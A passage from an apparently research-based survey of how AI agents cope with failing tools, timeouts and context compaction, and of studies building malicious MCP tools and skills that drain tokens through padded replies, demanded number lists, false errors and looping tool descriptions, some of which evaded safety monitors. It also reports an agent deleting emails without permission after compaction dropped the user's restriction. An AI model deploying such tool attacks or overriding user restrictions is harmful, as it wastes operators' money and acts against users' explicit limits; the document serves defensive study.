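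Client software handles timeouts in different ways. Ozamatash, in *Add timeout reset on progress notifications*, wrote code for one MCP library that restarts the timeout when the server reports progress, with a configurable maximum for the whole call. ContextVM-org (2026), in *Add progress-aware request timeout reset*, proposed a similar reset for another library, but developers have to switch it on.

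Cursor, a coding agent, may have the opposite problem. A user complained in *ACP MCP client should reset JSON-RPC tool-call timeout on notifications/progress* that Cursor's command-line version ends every tool call after about 60 seconds, even if the server reports progress. The user added that the time a person takes to approve the call seems to count towards the 60 seconds. A rigid limit like this stops a stalling tool quickly, but it also cuts off tools that legitimately need two minutes. If the model then calls the tool again, the work starts from the beginning and fails at the same point.

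Two changes in the July revision make it harder to limit the total wait with a timeout on each request. First, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes the option to resume an interrupted response, so a client now has to send the call again as a new request. This suits a protocol in which any copy of a server can answer any request. But each new request normally gets a new timeout, so a hostile server could keep the client trying by dropping the connection shortly before each timeout, unless the host limits the number of attempts or the total time.

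The other change affects long jobs, which MCP handles through an optional extension called Tasks. A server can answer a call immediately with a reference to a task, and the client then polls for the result. Each poll gets a quick answer, so no single request times out, however long the task takes. Waiting this way uses few tokens only if the host's code does the polling rather than the model.

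## Tests with failing tools and overfilled contexts

Researchers use fault injection to test how agents cope with failing tools. A test harness between the agent and its tools replaces some replies with timeouts, rate-limit errors or partial data, and the researchers compare the results with those of undisturbed runs. Other experiments leave the tools alone and let the context grow until the host has to compact it. None of these tests has an attacker, but a hostile tool could create the same conditions. The tests mostly measure whether tasks fail, and few record token use or waiting time.

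### Rate limits that a retry can fix

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both now several generations old, on twenty short tasks such as booking a meeting or finding the cheapest flight. A program, rather than another model, checked the final state, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed seat. Each model ran in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its own failures.

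The benchmark defines a soft rate limit, which is a 429 error that a retry can overcome, and a hard one, such as a suspended account, that no retry can fix. The fault setting in the reported experiments included only the soft kind. A separate set of 320 runs compared the types of fault, with 80 for each type.

| Injected fault | Successful runs out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 | 98.75% |
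| Partial replies only | 78 | 97.5% |
| Mixture of faults | 77 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage. That may be right, but they caused only two more failed runs than mixed faults and four more than timeouts, and differences that small can easily arise by chance. The main experiments, some of which also reworded the tasks, showed larger losses from mixed faults: 7.5% for ReAct and 10% for Reflexion.

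Gupta reports that agents tended to abandon the task after a rate-limit error instead of trying again. In the published algorithm, the harness makes a new random draw at every tool call, so at the fault rate used (17.5%), an immediate retry would work more than four times in five. The agents that gave up lost tasks that one more call would probably have saved. The simulated rate limit also had no cooldown, so the test didn't measure how agents behave when they have to wait.

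Reflexion's extra step didn't help agents recover from faults. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and made 1.2 additional tool calls per fault, while Reflexion agents recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made 1.8.

ReliabilityBench reports costs only as totals for each model. The 480 main runs used about 1.19 million tokens with either model, which cost $0.12 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and $9.77 on GPT-4o because the models are priced differently. Gupta doesn't break the totals down by fault, so we can't tell how much a rate-limit error adds to the cost. The tasks were also small, averaging about 2,500 tokens per run. That is less than a fifth of the Cloudflare error page described earlier, so context flooding could hardly have occurred.

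### A mix of faults taken from bug reports

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, wanted their injected faults to resemble reported failures. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 public code repositories of MCP tool servers and took up to 200 recent issues and proposed code changes from each. Removing duplicates, build problems and non-English text left 57,240 discussion threads. GPT-4o sorted these by the type and duration of the failure. Two researchers also labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, with high agreement.

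About three quarters of the threads described no failure. Of the 13,824 failures with a usable label, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies that arrived without an error, and 10% were delayed or missing replies. Permanent failures, which recur on every call until somebody fixes the cause, made up 91.3%, and transient failures made up 0.75%.

These percentages don't show how often rate-limit errors occur in practice. Few people file a bug report about a 429 error that went away after a minute. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures, so they call the result a stress profile.

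They then used this profile to inject faults into agents running on gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. The experiment covered 25 tasks and three agent frameworks, with three repeats of each combination, and another model scored every run from 0 to 10. With faults, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23, although more than nine in ten runs still finished and most delivered an answer.

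The size of that 60% drop depends heavily on two features of the test. A permanent fault affects every later tool call in the run, so switching tools doesn't help and many of the tasks became nearly impossible. The scoring also gave little credit for admitting this. One agent explained that it couldn't reach the map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. The drop reflects both poor recovery and tasks that no agent could have completed properly.

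### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues claim in their study's subtitle that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". Their main evidence is that a larger and a smaller model kept almost the same share of their normal scores when tools failed. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from the larger model keeping 39 percentage points less to it keeping 37 points more.

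The larger model also finished fewer runs under faults, 91.1% against 95.6%. About half of that gap existed without faults, and the rest could be chance. The larger model received more faults per run, 4.6 on average against 3.9, and its answers scored higher when it finished (3.68 against 3.26). The data therefore show no advantage for the larger model but can't rule out a modest one, and both models come from the same family.

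*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compares nine newer models, does find some benefit from size. Across the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.85 percentage points higher on undisturbed tasks, but a recovery rate only 4.88 points higher after faults. The six models come from four developers and differ in much more than size. The overall recovery rate also includes faults in which a tool returns a plausible but wrong value. The models rarely recovered from those, which flattens the trend. Still, on this evidence, an operator who moves to a larger model should expect more improvement in ordinary work than in the handling of broken tools.

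### Retrying, switching and stopping

Zhu and colleagues built 400 tasks in which they could make a chosen tool fail either once or permanently. Retrying fixes a one-off failure, but after a permanent one the agent has to use another tool, or stop if there is none.

When their instructions warned that tools might fail and advised them what to do, the nine models recovered from 81% of one-off explicit errors but only 38% of permanent ones. The warning made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 77% of undisturbed tasks. With one-off errors, it completed 49% without the warning and 75.5% with it. With permanent errors, it completed 27% without the warning and 39.5% with it. Host software can also choose a remedy according to the type of failure. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal,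 2026) reports 98.8% success for this approach, compared with 94.5% for retries alone.

A server that answers every call with a 429 is hard for an agent to handle because the error looks temporary but never ends. Iannillo and colleagues found that models tended to treat all failures as temporary. In the examples they read of the larger model's reasoning in one framework, it never identified a fault as permanent. It usually attributed the failure to a badly formed request and changed a detail. In another framework, an agent whose three tools had all rejected its calls noted that it could stop, then kept trying until it ran out of turns.

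Agents were not usually this persistent. After a failed call, they called a different tool 57% of the time, stopped using tools 22% of the time and retried the same tool 21% of the time. The framework that made the most calls counts most in these averages. It switched tools after 68% of failures, while the other two most often stopped using tools.

Only 38 of the 450 runs with faults contained three or more calls in a row to the same failing tool. The longest such series had twelve retries. Among runs with a retry loop, the highest token use was 107,849, in a run that made 52 tool calls. Iannillo and colleagues give no fault-free token count for that task, so these figures don't yield an amplification factor. Across all runs, faults did not significantly change the number of tool calls in any framework, even though permanent errors ruined many answers. High token use was probably confined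 to the few runs with retry loops.

A retry can also do harm when the first attempt worked. If a booking service makes a reservation but its confirmation is lost or arrives too late, an agent that tries again may end up with two reservations. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested this situation with alerts and support tickets. Idempotency means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. Three simple versions of the host software each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the target system accepted the change once and rejected the repeat.

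A fuller version of the software gave each action a fixed identity and checked the target after a failure. It repeated no actions, but it handled only about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest version. When Xu switched off only the check, the software still repeated no actions but could no longer determine whether an action had happened.

Xu replayed recorded model outputs instead of running a model in each trial, so the study tests host software rather than a model's judgement about when to retry. It does show that a slow reply can cause a wrong result as well as a delay.

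### Where an attack would differ

The harnesses in these studies choose faults at random or follow a fixed plan, but an attacker can choose each reply based on what the agent does.

| Study | How the harness chooses faults | What the study reports about cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta | At random for each tool call | Total tokens and dollars per model |
| Iannillo and colleagues | At random, weighted by bug reports | Tool calls, and tokens for the worst retry loops |
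| Zhu and colleagues | A set error at a set point in each task | Unnecessary tool calls |
| Xu | Set points before, during or after an action | Speed, delay and storage, but no tokens |

This matters most for estimates of cost. Most agents soon abandon a tool that always fails, so these tests give little idea of how much a tool could add to the bill by keeping the agent busy with plausible work. An attacker who only wants the task to fail doesn't need to keep the agent working, since simple permanent errors already do a great deal of damage. Iannillo and colleagues exclude attackers from their study and warn that its results would understate the worst case if an attacker were involved.

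None of the four studies reports varying the length of the error text. Iannillo and colleagues' harness returns a plain MCP error. Their models had a context window of 16,000 tokens, so a single 14,000-token error page would have filled most of it. Zhu and colleagues count tool calls, so a twenty-token error counts the same as a full web page.

### Accuracy in a long context

Bulky replies may also make a model less accurate before the context window is full. Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that models underuse information in the middle of a long context, and Hong and colleagues reported in 2025 that performance declines as the input grows, even when the relevant information is present. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls one pressure that leads agents to compact their history before they reach the limit "context rot".

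More recent evidence on agents is indirect and more reassuring. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its behaviour, and varied the point at which the host compacted the history. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with million-token windows, scored about the same whether the host compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000, so the longer context did no measurable harm.

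That result doesn't show that a flood is harmless to accuracy. The text in these contexts came from the agent's own work and much of it was presumably useful, while a flood is useless text. A later compaction point also means that the context gets longer and the host compacts it less often, so any harm from the extra length could cancel out the benefit of fewer summaries. The samples were small, with two runs per task and setting and only three papers to reproduce.

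The compaction point did affect the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window. It scored 0.38 at reproducing papers with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more, but showed no such difference at rebuilding programs. Useless text could hurt a model like this by using up room. If compaction comes at 360,000 tokens and error pages take up 200,000 of them, only 160,000 tokens of other material fit before the host cuts the history. The experiment didn't test that situation, so the result for compaction at 160,000 tokens is only a rough guide to it.

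### Restrictions lost in compaction

According to *Context Compaction Theory*, an agent may still store its full history after compaction, but it no longer works from that history, so anything the summary leaves out stops influencing its decisions.

Summaries usually preserve what the agent needs to continue, such as the goal, progress and next steps. A restriction like "ask me before you delete anything" is easy to lose because the agent can carry on without it. The user may see no sign of the loss until the agent violates the restriction.

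After a reported incident of email deletion, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether an agent would still follow an instruction once its history had been compacted. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120B to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The host compacted the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. A scripted user message then prompted the agent to continue, but did not give it permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions.

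The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75, but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Losing the instruction therefore made a violation much more likely. Repeating it in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted fifteen different restrictions into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research tasks. The compaction methods they tried kept 17% of them on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost almost everything from the start of the session, while summaries by GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the kind of session. Most of the other summarising models were small or open-weight, so the average may not apply to the best current ones. No method kept more than 28.6% of a separate set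 of 126 restrictions that people had written in real GitHub issues.

The length of the history had a strong effect. In tool-using sessions, the better methods kept about 90% of restrictions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as it grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length throughout, so they had less space for each part of a longer history. Wang and colleagues lengthened many of these histories by joining unrelated sessions, which made them more like a flood of useless text than an agent's ordinary work would be.

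A large tool reply could therefore make a restriction more likely to be lost in two ways, by triggering compaction sooner and by giving the summary more text to cover. In the earlier ten-call example, seven error pages would be enough to push the history past the 100,000-token mark used in the email test. Wang and colleagues didn't use error pages as filler. The second effect could be weaker for errors than for varied text, because a good summary might easily leave out repeated errors. The first effect doesn't depend on the quality of the summary, because the host decides when to compact by counting tokens.

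Further compactions make the loss worse. The program-rebuilding task used by Salle and colleagues has three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth. Ten compactions is realistic for a long job, since the GPT models in the study averaged 15 to 28 per run with compaction at 160,000 tokens.

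Salle and colleagues explain that scores can stay level while rules disappear because the agent can reread its code and notes on disk, but the rules exist only in the context. In records of real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In the weather task, the agent has no files to reread. If the user asked for a city with no chance of rain and the summary omits that condition, the agent can still compare all five forecasts and recommend the warmest city, even if rain is forecast there.

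## Experiments with malicious tools

Other researchers have gone beyond fault injection by building malicious tools and measuring how many tokens agents use on them. Some of these tools pad their replies with useless text, while others withhold the result until the agent has completed a series of pointless steps. Reported amplification factors range from about 2 to more than 14,000. But the studies count different tokens and divide by different baselines, so a larger factor doesn't necessarily mean a higher cost.

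### Padded replies

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some attacked and some benign, on six model families, including older models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. An attacked session starts with a request of 2 to 10 tokens and a tool that looks ordinary, such as a document search. The tool returns padded partial results with a hint that one more call will return the rest.

The researchers built six versions of this attack. They also calculated the cost of 78 sessions for which they had list prices.

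| Attack | What the tool does | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Returns similar padding every time | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Polymorphic | Changes the format and length of the padding | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Cross-tool | Sends the agent on to another tool, and so on | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Stealth | Starts with small replies and enlarges them later | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
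| Long output | Gets the model to write at length | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Adaptive | Enlarges its replies for as long as the agent keeps calling | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| None (benign) | Works normally | 9 | $0.014 | $0.025 |

The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and the most expensive benign one cost $0.025. The median attacked session cost $0.72, about 50 times the benign median of $0.014. These figures price all input at the full rate, without any caching discount. The crudest attack was also the most expensive. The stealth and adaptive versions start small to stay below an alarm threshold, and on these figures they do less than half as much damage.

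### What a factor of 14,293 means

The paper's headline figure is a maximum amplification of 14,293, which is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. The same measure gave 73 for the long error pages in the ten-call example, where the first call held 10,000 tokens. In these experiments the user's request was at most ten tokens long, and a small first call makes the amplification very large.

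If the first call held 100 tokens, a factor of 14,293 would mean about 1.43 million input tokens over the session. If a coding agent with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions received the same replies over fifty calls, its factor would be about 190, even though the attacker would have added the same number of tokens.

The record session was also far from typical. The 243 runs averaged about six turns, and the direct attack used blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens. Even at 1,000 tokens per reply, six calls add only 15,000 tokens of re-reading, so the record session must have run much longer or returned much more text per turn.

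Benign sessions also amplify their input, so the next table compares the median amplification factors of two attacks with the benign median for the same model. The ratios are approximate because they assume that benign and attacked sessions had similar first calls.

| Model | Benign median | Direct attack | Ratio to benign | Adaptive attack | Ratio to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 5,778 | 162 | 440 | 12 |
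| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2 | 107 | 3.0 | 331 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.3 | 39.8 | 0.9 | 119 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 23.7 | 4,337 | 183 | 269 | 11 |
| Nemotron-120B | 55.1 | 3,600 | 65 | 1,426 | 26 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 1.0 | 834 | 834 | 1,011 | 1,011 |

Most of the ratios are still large with a fairer baseline, so the attack is real, but they vary widely between models. Qwen's benign sessions each consisted of a single call, so its baseline is exactly 1 and its ratios are the highest in the table. On Llama, the direct attack did no better than benign use because all nine runs ended within two turns.

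Llama was still vulnerable to some versions of the attack. The stealth version reached a median of 113 calls. At least half of the polymorphic runs ended after one call, but one reached 2,437. An operator therefore can't rely on a model to stop early, even if it usually does.

These results suggest that the number of turns matters more than the size of each reply. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the average factor and the average number of turns. When they counted only the first two, three or four turns of 44 recorded attacks, the average factor for the more vulnerable models fell from about four times that of the less vulnerable ones to about one and a half times.

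### Padding with the number of steps held equal

To separate the effect of padding from that of extra steps, the researchers compared sessions that all had four turns and four tool calls. They ran five sessions of each kind on each provider, Groq and Mistral, and every session completed its task. Compared with benign sessions, the direct attack cost 1.25 times as much on Groq and 1.31 times as much on Mistral, while the adaptive attack cost 1.19 times as much on Groq and 1.24 times as much on Mistral. The stealth attack cost 12% less than benign sessions on Groq and the same on Mistral.

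An increase of 25% to 31% is far smaller than a factor of thousands. It probably understates the danger, because holding the number of steps equal excludes one part of the attack, keeping the agent busy. Four calls also give the model few chances to re-read tool replies. In the formula for total input, it reads them six times over four calls but 1,225 times over fifty. The comparison shows that padding does little in a short session, so a host that keeps sessions short is at much less risk from it.

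In the same comparison, caching halved the cost on Mistral, where 58% of the input came from the cache, but saved less than 1% on Groq, where only 2% did. Caching also made the benign sessions cheaper, so it had little effect on the ratio of attacked to benign costs. Even with the discounts, the attacked sessions cost 16 to 37 times as much as the first call. They cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as benign sessions of the same length.

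All forty sessions together would have cost only about 3.5 cents without caching. In another test, on the model gpt-oss-120B, two-turn attacked sessions cost about a third of a cent each. The fastest spending rate that Zhang and colleagues observed, with two sessions running at a time, would take 86 minutes to reach $10. When they staggered the sessions, it would have taken more than 16 hours. A hostile tool of this kind needs long sessions or many victims to do serious financial damage.

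Other researchers can't yet check these results against the original records because Zhang and colleagues released neither their code nor their data, citing the risk of misuse. Their records of the main runs also omit the maximum number of turns, a serious gap because that limit affects how large a factor can become.

### Large replies and false errors

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu et al., 2026) tested the same agent against bulky tool output and errors. The test used 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests about things like flights, orders and phone contracts. The unprotected agent had an ordered plan of subtasks but no special limits on spending. It ran on two recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

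| Attack at full strength | Qwen, tokens per task | DeepSeek, tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 139,300 |
| One reply padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | about 720,000 |
| Up to four extra messages of 128 KiB | 274,700 | about 221,000 |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | about 180,000 |

A single padded reply multiplied the Qwen agent's token use by five, while four false timeouts added only 22%. But the timeouts lowered the agent's task completion rate from 76% without an attack to 43%, a larger drop than the padded reply caused.

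Padding reduced task success less than timeouts did. Chen and colleagues tested padding of 64, 128, 256 and 512 KiB. Judging by the gaps they report between this agent and their protected one, this agent completed about 66% of tasks on average across the four sizes. The same calculation gives about 55% for one to four timeouts. An attacker would therefore do better to use padding to run up the bill and a few short errors to make the task fail.

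Each false timeout was a 256-byte message that arrived immediately with an instruction to retry, and the harness skipped the real tool call. Four of them contain perhaps 300 tokens of text but added 38,900 tokens to the average task, so nearly all of the increase must come from extra model calls. Some agents may also have given up early, as Gupta's tended to do, which would save tokens but lower the success rate.

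The 512 KiB reply is about eleven times the size in bytes of Cloudflare's HTML error page, but 64 KiB of padding was enough to raise Qwen's use from 179,400 to 285,500 tokens. The padding repeats one simple English sentence, so 64 KiB of it probably comes to between 9,000 and 11,000 tokens. The Cloudflare page has more, at 14,252, because its markup splits into many short tokens. A single web-page error could therefore plausibly increase the token use of a task like these by more than half.

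By the same estimate, the 512 KiB reply is 75,000 to 87,000 tokens long. It added 733,400 tokens, so the model processed it roughly eight to ten times.

The attack with extra messages puts a similar total amount of text into the session but added only 95,300 tokens, roughly what the model would process if it read each message once. Chen and colleagues call this attack persistent, but the figures suggest that the text didn't stay in the history for long. The harness also inserted the text as a user message, which a tool can't normally do. The large tool reply therefore represents context flooding better, although task success still fell to 57% with the extra messages at full strength.

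### Tools that hold back the answer

A tool that sends short replies can still use up an agent's tokens by making the agent write long calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified MCP servers so that each tool requires a long list of numbers with every call. If the list is complete, the tool reports progress and requests the next step. If the agent has abbreviated the list, the tool requests a correction. The tool returns the real result, unchanged, only after a set number of steps. The agent can then answer the user correctly, so checking the final answer doesn't reveal the attack.

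The researchers changed only text that the model reads, such as descriptions of arguments and progress notices. A search program tried many small edits and kept those that produced long exchanges and correct answers. In some cases, the search improved reliability more than length. With Qwen-3-32B, a hand-written version produced 37,425 tokens per query, but only 51% of queries ended with both a successful attack and a correct answer. The optimised version produced 65,273 tokens per query and raised that share to 81%.

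The tests ran six models on 464 simple queries in a simulator. Under attack, the models wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, compared with 87 to 1,298 with the normal servers. Mistral Large had the largest relative increase, 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255, although it wrote the fewest tokens of any model under attack. Seed-32B wrote the most, 90,298 tokens, but its increase was only 95-fold because it wrote 950 without an attack.

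These totals include only output tokens. The lists also stay in the agent's history, so the model re-reads them on later calls. If six tool calls produce 57,255 tokens of lists, split equally, the model re-reads about 200,000 tokens by the time it answers. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, writing the lists would cost $0.86, and re-reading them without caching would add $0.60.

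Task success stayed fairly high. Depending on the model and query set, 76% to 96% of attacked runs produced both the intended long exchange and a correct answer. With normal servers, 84% to 100% of runs succeeded. The first range excludes runs in which the attack failed but the task succeeded, which may explain some of the difference. Two safety models that read the complete record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs.

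The attack also slowed other users of the same machine. When Zhou and colleagues ran a benign workload alongside the attacked agents, its speed in tokens per second fell by about half on average and by 66% in the worst case. The attacked agents filled between 35% and 74% of the memory that the server uses for conversations in progress, compared with less than 1% normally. A customer who pays a provider per token would mainly notice a higher bill. A company that runs models on its own hardware would also have slower responses for all its users.

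### The same trick in a working agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a very similar design in OpenClaw, an agent program that users extend with third-party skills. A skill is a file of instructions, often with a script. The malicious skill's instructions describe the number list as a check that the data provider requires, and its script releases the correct data after the last stage. The lightest version calls for 50 numbers in each of two stages, and the heaviest for 2,000 in each of five.

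The study used three commercial models with real billing: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In an earlier version of the work, Zhang and colleagues reported that the attack used 6 to 7 times the normal number of tokens, and about 9 times in one costly configuration that failed. The current version gives a wider range, with the median total input under attack between 2.7 and 16.4 times the median for normal requests on the same model. These figures include runs that failed, timed out or compacted their history, some of which were expensive.

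Different baselines explain much of the gap between the factors of 658 and 16, which come from much the same attack. Zhou and colleagues get 658 by dividing by the few hundred output tokens of a simple query. Dong, Lu and colleagues get 16 by dividing by the whole input of a working agent, including its system instructions, tool descriptions and installed skills. A large starting prompt adds tokens to the normal run and so reduces the factor.

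A model in a simulator has to write out the list itself, but an OpenClaw agent can use a command line to generate the same list with a short script. Some agents did this, while others wrote out the numbers as told or spent a long time on trial and error. The researchers then made a version of the skill that changes one number in the list at every stage, so an agent can't simply reuse its previous list. They acknowledge that a capable agent could adapt its script to this change.

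OpenClaw includes the instructions for every enabled skill in the starting prompt of every model call. A malicious skill can therefore use extra tokens even if the agent never calls it, though far fewer than when the agent works through the skill's stages.

Whether a user notices depends on how they run the agent. A chat window shows the tool calls, while a terminal may show only a summary of progress. A scheduled task may show nothing and could run the skill repeatedly. Dong, Lu and colleagues turned off scheduled runs to limit their own costs, so they did not measure that case.

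### Tools that send the agent in circles

The attacks described so far rely on a tool that the agent needs for its task. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, instead added fourteen malicious tools to a normal collection. Some make the agent repeat more and more text. Others lead it through stages of analysis and checking and then back to the beginning, or add side tasks such as listing unusual cases. The tools' descriptions present these steps as compulsory, so the agent may call them during almost any task.

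Each call looks reasonable by itself, and the cost comes from the circle. The tools needed no optimisation and contain only trivial code.

In the main test, the coding agent Qwen-Code worked on seven programming problems, first with 44 normal tools and then with the 14 malicious ones added. The figures in the table are averages per problem and include both input and output.

| Model | Tokens, normal tools | Tokens, malicious tools added | Factor | Time, normal tools | Time, malicious tools added |
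|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 176 s | 449 s |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 82 s | 2,260 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 77 s | 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 222 s | 1,580 s |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 89 s | 925 s |

MiniMax-M2 has the highest factor, but GLM-4.6 used five times as many tokens. At $3 per million, GLM's average of 33.8 million tokens would cost about $100 without caching, and perhaps a tenth of that if the agent read nearly all of them from a cache. These totals are by far the largest in any of the attack studies.

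The results come from a small sample with some extreme cases. On one problem, GLM used 123 million tokens, 971 times its normal amount. If the average weights all seven problems equally, that one accounts for just over half of GLM's total. The experiment also set very generous limits of 1,000 turns per session and 20 successive tool calls per turn. Several runs used up their entire budget without producing an answer.

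The table is also the best evidence on lost time. MiniMax-M2 normally needed less than a minute and a half per problem, but took 38 minutes with the malicious tools. The agent spent the extra time doing unnecessary work, not waiting for a server.

Lee and colleagues also tested a simpler ReAct agent, which chose from 100 random tools with or without the malicious ones. Token use rose by a factor of up to 14.6, and the effect on accuracy depended on the task. On difficult science questions, most models kept between 90% and 102% of their normal accuracy while using up to 11 times as many tokens. On a set of short programming tasks, three models fell below 10% accuracy. The researchers suggest that programming and mathematics require repeated checking, and that the malicious tools can interfere at each check. The agent then runs out of budget or spoils a correct solution by refining it.

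In most comparisons, agents used at least as many tokens with a mix of normal and malicious tools as with the fourteen malicious tools alone. With GLM-4.7 on the programming tasks, the increase in token use went from a factor of 7.6 to 14.6 when the normal tools were present. Lee and colleagues suspect that the normal calls make the loop of calls less regular and harder for the model to recognise. They also blocked words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin another round of reasoning, but this didn't reliably prevent the loops. The extra tokens came from the number of calls, which shorter reasoning in each call doesn't reduce.

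An agent can also take a wasteful route when its tools are not malicious. *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) leaves the tools and the model unchanged and rewords the user's request so that it means the same thing but the agent takes a longer path to the answer. The attacker needs access to the request, which the operator of a tool server doesn't have.

### Why the factors can't be ranked

| Study | Tokens counted | Baseline | Highest factor | Effect on the task |
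|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input | First call of the same session | 14,293 | No failures in the forty four-step sessions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output | Same queries, normal server | 658 | 76–96% success with the attack working, against 84–100% normally |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output | Same problems, normal tools only | 142 | From almost none to near-total failure |
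| Dong, Lu and colleagues | Input | Median normal request, same model | 16.4 | Failed runs included in the factor |
| Chen and colleagues | Input and output | Same tasks, no attack | 5.1 | Success from 76% to 43%, with false timeouts |

The order of this table is a poor guide to which attack is the most dangerous. The highest factor comes from a measure on which benign sessions already have median scores of up to 55. Lee and colleagues' loops, with a factor of 142, used the most tokens. The factor of 5.1 came from a single reply, whereas the others required repeated calls to the hostile tool.

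The researchers' limits also affect the results. Zhou and colleagues' simulator let a model write at most 16,384 tokens at a time, and their comparison attack used six tool calls. Six full-length calls come to about 98,000 tokens, close to the largest average under attack, 90,298. With a higher limit, the same attack might well have produced a higher factor.

Prices also differ between input, cached input and output tokens. The most useful figures for an operator are the extra tokens of each kind, the extra dollars and minutes, and the number of tasks lost, which can be compared with the agent's normal use and existing limits. None of the five studies gives all of these figures for the same runs.

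### Long rate-limit errors remain untested

None of these experiments sent agents long rate-limit errors. The 512 KiB reply and the padded replies of Zhang and colleagues look like successful results. In the attacks with number lists, the model writes most of the text. The false timeouts are errors, but they are short.

The results with Qwen allow a rough estimate of what long errors would do. If each of the four false timeouts had been as long as Cloudflare's 14,252-token page, and the agent had read the first page nine times, the second eight, the third seven and the fourth six, the pages would have added about 430,000 tokens and raised the average task from 218,300 tokens to around 650,000. If the agents had reacted as they did to the short errors, fewer than half of the tasks would have succeeded. Long false errors could thus increase token use, as padded replies do, and also make tasks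 fail, as short false errors do. But agents may give up sooner when they see a page of markup, which would reduce token use and perhaps the success rate as well.

Enforced waiting is untested too. The false timeouts arrived immediately, so they don't show what happens when a tool really is slow or when a server specifies a cooldown of several minutes. An experiment on waiting would need to record how long the host waits, how often the model polls and whether the cache expires during the wait.

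Defenders could use the same methods against an agent that breaks into their network. Zhang and colleagues cite *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) as work on proactive network defences against agents. A defender could set up a service that legitimate users have no reason to visit and have it answer every request with a large page or a false error. In the customer-service tests, four short timeouts reduced success far more than they raised costs. If intruding agents react the same way, false errors would stop them more effectively than large pages.

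## Reports and surveys of deployed agents

The documented cases of deployed agents overspending or filling their own context look like accidents. Users have reported faulty retry code, missing limits and oversized inputs, and researchers have found similar flaws in published code. Neither group has confirmed an attack through tool replies.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which an agent overspent. Khan, an independent researcher, searched the GitHub issues of 21 agent software projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each project had at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway spending.

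Khan calls 63 of the 110 "confirmed", meaning that a user described reproducible overspending. The label does not mean that anyone checked the bill. Most of the other 47 are feature requests or cases where a maintainer admitted that the software had no working budget control.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause.

| Main cause | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
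| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
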